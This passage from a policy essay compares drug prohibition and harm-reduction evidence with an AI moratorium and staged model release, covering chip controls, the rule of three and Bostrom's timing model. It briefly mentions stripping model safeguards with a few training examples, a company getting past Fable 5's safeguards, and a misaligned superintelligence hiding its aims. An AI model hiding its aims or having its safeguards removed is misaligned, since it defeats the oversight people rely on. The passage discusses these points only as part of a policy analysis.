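The long-term results look worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) followed the same states to 2017, by which time dealers were mixing fentanyl into heroin and cocaine. A state one standard deviation more exposed to the change had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people that year. The new pill seems to have driven people into an illegal market just before that market became much more dangerous. But a longer follow-up also makes it more likely that something else about those states, such as how early fentanyl arrived, explains part of the difference.

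Britain may have had a smaller version of this problem. When it banned a wide range of new synthetic stimulants, users appear to have gone back to cocaine, and *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* reports a sharp rise in cocaine detected in people who had died.

### The iron law of prohibition

Some writers see a general rule behind such cases. In a 1986 essay, Richard Cowan, a campaigner for legal cannabis, called it the iron law of prohibition: "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become."

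Suppose a drink is either half a litre of beer, which costs 10 cents to make, or a twentieth of a litre of spirits, which costs 20 cents. If hiding and moving each litre costs t cents, a smuggler pays 10 + 0.5t for a drink of beer and 20 + 0.05t for a drink of spirits. Spirits become cheaper than beer once t exceeds about 22 cents. Tougher enforcement raises t, which gives smugglers a reason to choose the more compact product.

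Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) reviews the evidence for the claim that bans make drugs more potent. Alcohol fits the claim well, since estimates suggest the average potency of drinks rose by 150% under Prohibition. In 2017 Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis, two public health experts, argued that the shift from painkillers to heroin and then fentanyl followed the same pattern. By one estimate, all the illicit fentanyl that entered the United States in 2016 would have fitted into about ten industrial barrels.

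But potency also rises without prohibition. Keith Humphreys, a psychiatry professor at Stanford, argues that the cause is profit, citing stronger cannabis in states that have legalised it and cigarettes with added nicotine. Jonathan Caulkins's slides, *Observations About Market Trends*, show that cannabis is also getting stronger in France, where it is illegal, so its legal status may have little to do with the trend. Caulkins also notes that much of the fentanyl arriving in the United States comes in pills that are less than 2% fentanyl. If saving space mattered so much, traffickers would press the pills after crossing the border.

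The supply cuts in Australia and the United States also count against Cowan's wording, because heroin and methamphetamine both became weaker when supply tightened. Smugglers want a compact product, but a street dealer who runs short has a reason to dilute it. Enforcement can therefore weaken a drug for a while and still favour a switch to a more compact one. Peter Reuter, who studies drug markets at the University of Maryland, dislikes the name "iron law" and finds the idea too simple, but thinks it describes something real, which seems about right.

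A drug's unpredictable strength may kill more people than its high strength. Fatal overdoses in the county that includes Indianapolis rose near places where police had seized opioids, and stayed higher for three weeks. The researchers suggest that people who had lost their usual dealer bought from someone they knew less well. Jennifer Carroll, one of the researchers, told Undark that people die because they cannot judge the dose.

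### Decriminalisation in Oregon and British Columbia

Oregon partly lifted its ban on drugs in February 2021. A person caught with a small amount of any drug then faced a $100 fine, which they could avoid by calling a helpline for a health screening. Selling drugs remained a crime.

Researchers disagree about whether Oregon's decriminalization law increased overdose deaths. Noah Spencer (2023), in *Does drug decriminalization increase unintentional drug overdose deaths?*, estimated that the law caused 182 extra deaths in 2021, an increase of 23%. Spruha Joshi and colleagues (2023) compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states and found no significant effect in the first year. Michael Zoorob and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, found an association that disappeared once they accounted for the spread of fentanyl, which reached Oregon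 at about the time the law changed. Zoorob's explanation is the most convincing, because fentanyl was also causing steep rises in deaths elsewhere in the western United States. But the evidence comes from one state where the two changes coincided, so nobody can rule out a modest effect in either direction.

Oregon's legislators made drug possession a crime again from September 2024, while researchers still disagreed, after complaints about public drug use and slow treatment funding. Deaths after that date can't easily settle the disagreement, because they were already falling across the country. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports 79,002 American opioid deaths in 2023 and 53,772 in 2024.

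In January 2023, British Columbia began a three-year pilot that let adults carry up to a combined 2.5 grams of opioids, cocaine, methamphetamine and MDMA. *Stable patterns, shifting risks* reports that many drug users buy and carry more than that, and that people widely saw the limit as arbitrary. In May 2024, at the province's request, the federal government made possession in public places illegal again. The province did not seek a renewal, and the pilot ended in January 2026.

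Dealers in both places kept selling the same unpredictable drugs. *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents* gives British Columbia's 2023 drug toxicity death rate as 46.8 per 100,000 people and says fentanyl was likely the main cause.

### Why frontier developers are easier to find

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why governments can control chips more easily than anything else that AI needs. People can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models, but a chip is a physical object. A large training run is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Regulators can count the chips and calculate how much computation they can do. Only a few companies can design the best chips, make them, or build the machines that print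 their circuits.

In this respect, chip supply resembles Australia's heroin market before 2001, when a few networks handled most of the imports. Chip supply may be even easier to control, because a new source of advanced chips takes many years to build, whereas methamphetamine producers found new chemicals within months. Frontier computing is also geographically concentrated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters and China about 15%, so an agreement between those two governments would cover around 90% of it.

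Smugglers would still get some chips through. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. Sastry and colleagues expect buyers cut off from the best chips to use larger numbers of weaker ones or rent computing power. Drug producers responded similarly when they lost access to a chemical, though adapting was faster and cheaper for them.

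### How long a limit on chips would last

The harder problem is that developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated this gain at about sixfold a year.

To see what that would do to a limit, take a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice manages perhaps 40% of that during training. If efficiency continued to improve sixfold a year, the same model would need:

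| Years from now | Operations | H100 chips running for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 880 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 |

After one year, a project would need about as many chips as that one smuggling network moved. In less than five years it would need only eight, the number that Yudkowsky and Soares would let a person own without monitoring. If efficiency only doubled each year, reaching eight chips would take about twelve years. The slower rate might be more realistic during a halt, because researchers would have fewer of the chips they need to test new algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban AI research as well as large training runs, largely to slow these efficiency gains.

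Evidence from Anthropic suggests that limits based on computing power are already out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A ban on runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed them. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. Anthropic prefers limits based on capability, so Kaplan's evidence supports the company's own position, but few people outside it could know how much computing power it used. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that controls on chips would slow progress even if they could not stop it.

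The iron law has an AI version. Gomes points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model under severe American chip restrictions, and said that it rivalled leading systems at a fraction of the cost. The restrictions may have pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency, but American companies with plenty of chips also became more efficient to save money, just as legal cannabis growers made stronger cannabis because customers paid for it. Restrictions may speed up a trend that would exist without them, but nobody has measured by how much.

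Inspectors would at first mainly visit large data centres, but they would have to look in more places as dangerous projects came to need fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone to protect privacy, but that exemption would let through a growing number of dangerous projects. Max Hodak's objection that enforcing a pause would require a surveillance state is probably wrong for the first year of a pause but could be right by the tenth. A government planning a long halt would have to accept much more intrusive monitoring later or shorten the halt to avoid it.

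A moratorium also can't recall models whose weights are already public. By 2025 the Hugging Face website hosted more than two million models, and many now run on ordinary computers. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Running a model doesn't use it up, whereas drinkers under alcohol prohibition used up existing stocks and had to find new supplies.

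### The American rule on remote access

Current chip controls are a partial test of what bans leave behind. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese laboratories could still use Nvidia's chips in data centres in other countries. On 19 November 2026 a new American rule began to close that gap. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

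The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access completely. Moonshot may lose only part of its access, and it may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. If the forecast is right, though, losing access would halve the pace of a serious competitor without stopping it, so supply control would work here as a form of pacing.

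The United States took four years to restrict this route, even though the chips belonged to identifiable companies and Washington badly wanted to slow China down. A treaty would have to deal with such gaps faster, and with less goodwill among the countries enforcing it. Police could arrest the people who ran Australia's heroin networks, but if a government decided to build superintelligence in secret, other governments would have to detect the project and then threaten something serious enough to stop it.

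### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

Even a pause that everyone obeyed might leave behind what researchers call an overhang, a stored-up potential for more capable AI. Chips would keep improving while training stopped. When the pause ended, developers could use all the improvements at once, and capabilities might jump. A sudden jump could be worse for safety than steady progress because safety researchers and the public would have less time to adjust to each new level of capability.

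AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, where progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. The first jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years, though they did not quite return to the earlier trend. Few people were trying to break the record, so it may be a poor guide to the AI industry, which spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

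AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and when they resumed, they worked under strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field that has been shut down. And if AI companies buy most of the best chips, a pause would slow chip improvement too.

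Few technologies have been banned and then fully allowed again, so finding no clear example is only weak evidence that AI would behave the same way. How much an overhang grows also depends on what the pause covers. Gomes cites one estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year and hardware becomes 30% cheaper each year. At those rates, the same money would buy about 73 times as much effective training after a two-year pause that stopped only large training runs, but only about twice as much if the pause also stopped progress in algorithms. After a six-month pause of the kind Alexander imagines, the same money would buy about three times as much, even if research on algorithms continued.

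These figures probably overstate the jump, since research would slow down without large models to test it on. But they suggest that the overhang comes mostly from algorithms, and that people who want a long pause need either a limit on research or a plan to raise the limit on training gradually when the pause ends. A permanent pause can't end in a sudden jump, so critics who warn of both have to consider one unlikely if they consider the other very likely.

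### Which drug findings carry over

The Australian finding applies best to AI. Supply control can work for years if a few organisations control the supply and replacing them is slow, and frontier AI currently meets both conditions. The methamphetamine case is a warning, because producers recovered as soon as they found other ingredients. The nearest equivalent for AI is a better algorithm that needs fewer chips.

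The timing of a ban probably also matters for AI as it does for drugs. Caulkins thinks early efforts to keep illicit fentanyl out of the United States saved lives before 2014, when few people were using it. Prohibition, by contrast, tried to take away alcohol, which millions of people already enjoyed. Nobody yet depends on a superintelligence, so a ban on building one would face less resistance from users than a ban on today's chatbots, though companies and governments that expect to profit from it would still resist.

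The switch from OxyContin to heroin is more relevant to managed deployment than to a moratorium. People switched because they were dependent on opioids and Purdue had replaced the old pill. A halt to training would leave people with the AI models they already use, so most would have no reason to look for an illegal one. An AI company that adds a safeguard changes its product much as Purdue did. If a public model refuses to help with hacking, a determined hacker may download an open model and remove its safeguards. The public model's records would then show less misuse even if total misuse hadn't fallen, so a company can't judge a safeguard by its own records alone.

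The deaths after police seizures have no direct parallel under an AI moratorium, because they happened when people took drugs of unknown strength. The results from Oregon and British Columbia don't apply directly either, because the laws there changed the penalties for users and not for producers. Estimates of how much drinking survived Prohibition can't predict how much AI development would survive a moratorium. Thousands of bootleggers supplied a large market by each making a little alcohol, but a thousand AI projects with a few chips each can't easily combine to train a frontier model, at least while training needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together. A moratorium could therefore stop nearly all frontier training for a few years even if it stopped only the largest projects. After that, its success would depend on how quickly the small projects caught up.

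## Where the comparison breaks down

Drug researchers study harms that happen often, mostly to people who took the risk themselves, and they test treatments that stay the same for decades. An AI catastrophe would differ on every point. Some of these differences favour a moratorium and others favour continuing. The most important one for staged release is that even a long run of safe releases is weak evidence about a rare disaster. Medicines are also an awkward comparison for supporters of managed deployment, because governments ban a new medicine until its maker has shown that it is safe.

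### Who takes the risk

A person who injects heroin bears most of the danger. Their family, partners they infect and people they steal from may also suffer, but a stranger in another country is hardly affected. If developers lost control of a superintelligence, it could kill people who had never used AI. One reason for offering clean needles is that adults can decide to take risks with their own bodies and deserve help if they do. A company can't use that reason to justify a risk to everyone else, so this difference favours a moratorium.

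Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that developers need informed consent before they build superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, so he would settle for a solid majority of the world's population. Such a vote could go either way. But a moratorium also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a treatment that AI might find.

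Ordinary AI harms are more mixed. Someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot at least chose to ask, but a job applicant rejected by an employer's software made no such choice. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study of what AI regulators could borrow from the American drug regulator, distinguishes the organisations that buy AI systems from the people those systems are used on, who often have much less power.

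### Harms that researchers can count

Each opioid death is a separate event that officials record, so researchers can compare places and years, and governments can change policies that they see failing. Nobody could correct a policy after an AI disaster that killed everyone. Waiting for evidence of that harm before acting would therefore be a mistake, which again favours a moratorium. But supporters of a moratorium are asking for a large sacrifice to prevent something that has never happened, and they can't point to a death count as drug researchers can.

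Some AI harms may fall between these extremes. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares them with PFAS, a group of synthetic chemicals found in raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and the chemicals reached water supplies and people's blood long before public research caught up. Hiring software that ranks certain candidates slightly lower could similarly do damage a little at a time, and no one would be able to say which applicants lost a job because of it.

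Researchers could study such harms statistically, but they would probably miss them in a check of a few weeks between release steps. A moratorium on training wouldn't help much either, because the software causing the harms is already in use.

### One world and short-lived models

Evidence from randomised trials made maintenance treatment persuasive, but such trials need many comparable units, such as patients or towns. There is only one world, so researchers cannot assign some worlds to a moratorium and compare them with others. They can still run trials on ordinary AI harms that vary between users or places, but on catastrophe both sides have to rely on argument and indirect evidence. This difference favours neither policy.

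Trial results also go out of date much faster for AI. Methadone is the same molecule that Dole and Nyswander prescribed in the 1960s, so a doctor can still learn from the Hong Kong trial of 1979. AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing government approval of models. A two-year trial of such a model would end after the developer had replaced it. Even before then, a minor adjustment can change how safe the model is. Developers could partly solve this by testing a type of safeguard on several models, but they would still have to assume that it works on the next one.

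### Profit, dependence and benefits

Dependence keeps many people using heroin even when they risk prison, whereas AI companies respond to financial incentives. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks these companies are focused on short-term profits rather than on where AI is heading (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). If he's right, a government can change what they do by changing what is profitable.

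The AI Now Institute argues that the best time to regulate AI companies is before a product goes on sale, because a company that can't sell without permission has a strong reason to cooperate. Rich technology companies can treat a later fine as a business expense. This difference from drug policy favours restriction, whether as a moratorium or as strict managed deployment, and the scarcity of advanced chips makes restriction easier to enforce. But AI companies, unlike heroin users, can also fund lobbying against it.

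AI and heroin differ in their expected benefits. People who want to continue developing AI expect it to cure cancer, while nobody expects more heroin to do anything beyond relieving pain and giving pleasure. This difference is their strongest reason for saying that the drug comparison is unfair to them.

### How many safe releases would be enough?

A short run of releases without a disaster is weak evidence that a developer's safeguards work. Surgeons relied on similar evidence in the 1990s, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some reported that none of their patients had died. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out how little such a record proves. They used a rule that Hanley had published in 1983. If something has not happened in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n.

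The rule of three, as statisticians call it, follows from the chance of a clean record. If each release has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance that n independent releases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The table is based on an assumed 40 frontier releases a year across the whole industry.

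| Releases without a disaster | Highest risk per release compatible with the record | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9 months |
| 300 | 1% | 7.5 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 75 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 750 years |

A 1 in 10,000 risk of killing all eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths per release. Airlines can collect enough data to check for risks of this size. American commercial aviation operates more than ten million flights a year, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, so it completes the 30,000 needed in little more than a day. AI developers would need centuries to make that many releases.

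Thirty clean releases are compatible with a 10% risk per release and also with no risk at all, so the upper limit is not an estimate of the risk, and the record doesn't show that AI is dangerous either. But each clean release makes a lower risk more likely. Someone who starts out thinking the risk per release is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should put the chance that it is 1% at about 27% after 100 clean releases and about 5% after 300.

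Even those numbers are too optimistic. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains that the rule requires independent events with a constant probability, and frontier releases meet neither condition. Developers train models on much of the same text with similar methods, and they often build a new model from an earlier one. If a shared method has a hidden flaw, all the models built with it may have that flaw, and a situation that exposes it in one could expose it in the others.

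The correction researchers use for similarity among people in the same town gives a rough idea of how much similarity among related models matters. Suppose 300 releases come from 10 families of 30 models each, and ρ, which measures how alike the models in a family are, is 0.5. The releases would provide about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the upper limit on the risk would rise from 1% to around 15%.

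The risk probably isn't constant either, because developers keep making models more capable. If the first release carries a risk of 0.01% and the risk doubles each time, there is a 90% chance that the first ten releases all go well. The developer would then be more confident than ever, but the eleventh release would carry a risk of about 10%.

It may also be hard to tell whether a release was clean. The harm from PFAS took decades to become known. Häggström adds that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims or its intelligence.

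For catastrophic risks, then, developers can't rely on their track record. They need other evidence, such as an understanding of what happens inside a model or limits on what it could do if it tried to cause harm. Westover's objection that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case from such evidence is therefore serious, and it favours a moratorium on models capable of catastrophe.

The same arithmetic favours staged release when harms are common. If a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 conversations, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 conversations. A popular chatbot has that many within minutes, though the developer still has to recognise the failure.

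### Treating a model like a new medicine

Methadone clinics deal with a drug that people already use, whereas new medicines need government approval before companies can sell them. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton proposed treating AI like new medicines. He said on a podcast that a drug company has to spend about a billion dollars convincing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that AI should face at least that requirement. A Chinese report on the interview, IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), notes that OpenAI had recently shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. OpenAI made that decision itself, but under Hinton's rule it would also have to convince a regulator before releasing a model.

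The American system grew out of disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress also required clinical trials of effectiveness. *Certified Safe* suggests that frontier AI may now be where medicines were just before the 1937 poisonings.

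Comparing frontier models to medicines makes a moratorium look like the normal state of affairs. A company can't sell a medicine until it has passed its trials, and nobody complains that this is a moratorium. If the law treated frontier models the same way, the burden of proof would fall on people who wanted to release a model rather than on those who wanted to wait.

Drug law doesn't support a halt to training. It mainly restricts selling drugs and testing them on people, and companies remain free to invent new ones in their laboratories. The same rules applied to AI would let companies train any model they liked and would restrict only its release.

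*Certified Safe* therefore borrows more from the way American regulators approve aircraft. A company would need permission before any training run above some large amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list requirements, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the experiments succeeded, the regulator would issue a permit setting out how the company could use the model. The scheme starts this early because thieves might steal a model before release, or the company might use it internally without permission.

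Regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks rather than requiring it to be harmless. The AI Now Institute complains that AI policy has paid far too little attention to whether the benefits are real. Drug trials also can't rule out rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Regulators can accept this because patients choose to take the drug, doctors report problems, and the company can withdraw it. The medicine comparison is, if anything, too lenient on catastrophic risk, because none of these protections would help with a side effect that killed everyone at once, including people who had never taken the drug.

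An approval system also needs a test that a product can pass. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach works best for a particular application, because the regulator then knows which outcomes to check. It may be impossible to list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model could cause, and the institute suggests that systemic-risk rules for banks could be a better guide for these models. If Westover is right that nobody knows what would show a dangerously capable model to be safe, requiring approval for such models would impose a moratorium with no stated end, without anyone having argued for one directly.

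Some campaigners want both a moratorium and managed deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal dated 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before companies use or deploy certain AI systems, and ban the most dangerous ones. The institute has also called for a moratorium on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and public support, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast debate on the idea, *Superintelligence*.

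### Objections to an FDA for AI

In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said the administration was considering a rule that advanced models must be "proven safe" before release, as medicines are. The White House soon backed away from the idea. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, objects that a model is more like a publication than a medicine, and that American law usually punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission first. The comparison to a publication is reasonable for a chatbot that writes essays, but it fits less well when a model can break into computers on its own.

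Castro is more persuasive about time and politics. Regulators take five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, while developers replace their models within months. A government that had to approve every release could also punish a company it disliked by delaying its products. The Cato Institute makes the same objection and expects companies to gain influence over whoever approves the releases.

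A government can also interfere without an approval system. On 12 June 2026, the American government issued an export control order that effectively suspended Fable 5 around the world, after another company found a way past the model's safeguards and told officials. Sexton (2026) says in *Check Before Launch* that the order was not based on a systematic evaluation, and that the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no such order.

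Sexton, who works for the think tank Third Way, concludes that the United States needs compulsory tests under published rules. Congress would have to fund them. The government's own testing centre has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. He accepts that regulators like the FDA can take years to make a decision, and he considers licensing private auditors as one alternative. But companies would pay those auditors, who might then be reluctant to fail a model.

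The Fable 5 order shows that a model can be withdrawn quickly if it stays on its developer's servers. It also supports Castro's worry about politics, because Anthropic was in a dispute with the Department of War at the time.

### Waiting also costs lives

People who favour harm reduction have a more basic answer to the medicine comparison, which is that a regulator lets some patients die when it keeps a useful drug from them. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it reached Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays but doesn't say who made them. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments. The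 public blames officials when an approved drug kills someone but rarely when a patient dies waiting for one, so officials have a reason to be too cautious.

The parallel with AI is imperfect because the lives that a future AI might save are so far only a forecast. By contrast, patients in Europe were already taking propranolol while Americans waited, and doctors had tested methadone before governments refused to fund it.

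In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out what that forecast would imply. The paper surprised many readers because his earlier work did much to draw attention to the danger that AI could cause human extinction. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might be able to cure.

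His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

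(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the promise of very long lives. If superintelligence would give people only 20 extra years, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Few people want to give up superintelligence for ever, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. In his model these are 2.5% and about 0.07%. Let r be the rate at which research reduces the risk of disaster. Another year's wait is worthwhile as long as the fall in that risk outweighs the deaths in the meantime. His formula implies that the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

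(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The table applies this to four speeds of safety research.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2½ years | 4 years |

In the model, if research reduces the risk slowly, it is better to launch early because waiting makes so little difference. If the risk falls by 5% a year, the best choice is to launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone.

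Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. If people value distant years less or dislike gambling with their lives, the best wait usually becomes longer, but seldom by decades. He also expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study that system directly. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have such a system and then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before fully deploying it.

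That amounts to an argument against a moratorium today and for a long hold at the stage of internal use. It resembles Alexander's fallback plan, and both depend on the size of a company's lead.

Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could do harm. If it exempted national security, for instance, AI work might move into the armed forces, where the public would see less of it. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the analysis leaves out other important considerations.

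### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is future generations. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. In a 2003 paper he had counted everyone who might ever live, and found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Häggström finds the change infuriating. He thinks Bostrom can always disown the reckless conclusion by saying he was only exploring one point of view, while policymakers may take it literally. Bostrom stated the limitation clearly, so the charge of evasion seems unfair. But anyone who uses his figures against a moratorium has to defend leaving out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

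Häggström also doubts that people now alive would accept the trade. He guesses, without a survey to support him, that the average person, if offered a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030, would think the question crazy. Bostrom does consider how much people care about their relatives, and argues that old people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels out young people's wish to save their grandparents.

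The model also assigns the same value to a 32% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 32% of people, because the living lose the same number of years on average in both cases. Almost everyone would refuse a plan to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live much longer. Many would consider the chance of extinction even worse, because there might be no survivors to carry on. A defender could answer that killing people is morally different from allowing a risky technology to go ahead, but the model doesn't represent that difference.

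Some of the inputs also make waiting look worse than it is. A death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 more years of life, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The current rate is this low because most people alive today are still fairly young. With that rate, his formula gives an acceptable risk of about 12% instead of 32% when research cuts the risk by 5% a year, and about 6% instead of 19% when it cuts the risk by 10%. The acceptable risk would rise again as today's population aged.

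Bostrom's basic model also assumes that nothing except superintelligence will greatly lengthen lives. He agrees that an effective treatment for ageing from another source could justify waiting much longer, possibly 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. A moratorium that spared existing models and specialised medical systems, as Hendrycks proposes, would let some research on such treatments continue.

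Waiting would still lead to deaths, mostly among people who are already old or ill. Bostrom points out that they have the most to gain from an early launch, while young and healthy people have time to wait for a safer one. An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still reasonably want different policies.

His figures also give a rough value for d, the harm from delay in the earlier comparison of a pause with managed deployment. If a superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of waiting would do about 0.75% as much harm as a disaster that killed everyone alive. A six-month pause would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of disaster by more than about 0.4 percentage points, leaving aside the chance that the pause became permanent. A thirty-year halt would have to cut the risk by more than 20 points. Both thresholds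 would be lower if cures took years to reach patients, and far lower if the calculation included future generations.

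## How a staged release could test itself

A developer that releases a model to some customers before others already has two groups to compare. But it usually picks the early customers, so the groups differ from the start. If it chose them at random instead, it could measure how much harm a new model or safeguard causes or prevents. Nobody randomized early access to GPT-2 or Mythos Preview.

The method works only for harms that are common enough to count, which include some everyday harms. The rule of three shows why it can't be used for rare catastrophes. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal intent in a given week and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. These figures don't measure ChatGPT's effect on users, because some may have been suicidal before they used it. Randomly assigning similar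 users to two versions would show whether one leads to more crises than the other.

### Drawing lots for early access

If 250,000 people apply for early access to a model and the developer has room for half of them, it could turn away anyone who looks dangerous and draw lots among the rest. Researchers would then compare the winners of the draw with the losers, counting winners who never log in as winners, as careful drug researchers keep dropouts in the analysis. A pure lottery would have been unwise for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic wanted people who defend important systems to have it first. The company could still have admitted those people first and drawn lots for any remaining places.

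If everyone will get the model eventually, a stepped-wedge trial fits better. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, describe it as a rollout in which groups receive something one after another, in random order, until all of them have it. With four groups of customers it would look like this:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
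| A | Old model | New | New | New | New |
| B | Old model | Old model | New | New | New |
| C | Old model | Old model | Old model | New | New |
| D | Old model | Old model | Old model | Old model | New |

In period 3, researchers can compare groups A and B with groups C and D. If a wave of online fraud happens to begin in that period, it affects all four groups, so it doesn't distort the comparison. Researchers who only compared fraud before and after the release would wrongly attribute the wave to the new model. Packham's study of needle exchanges had a similar problem, because fentanyl may have reached some counties just as their exchanges opened.

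The design has limits. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* warns about carry-over, where the effects of one stage last into the next. For example, a user who became dependent on the old chatbot might have a crisis only after switching to the new one. The paper also says that delaying an intervention purely to measure its effect is justified only if people are genuinely unsure whether it helps. If a rollout has to happen in phases anyway, randomising the order is a reasonable way to learn from it.

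When the University of Wisconsin's health system introduced AI software that drafts notes of medical appointments, it couldn't reach all its staff at once, so it ran the rollout as a stepped-wedge trial, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. A developer that plans to release a model in steps could do the same.

### How many accounts a trial needs

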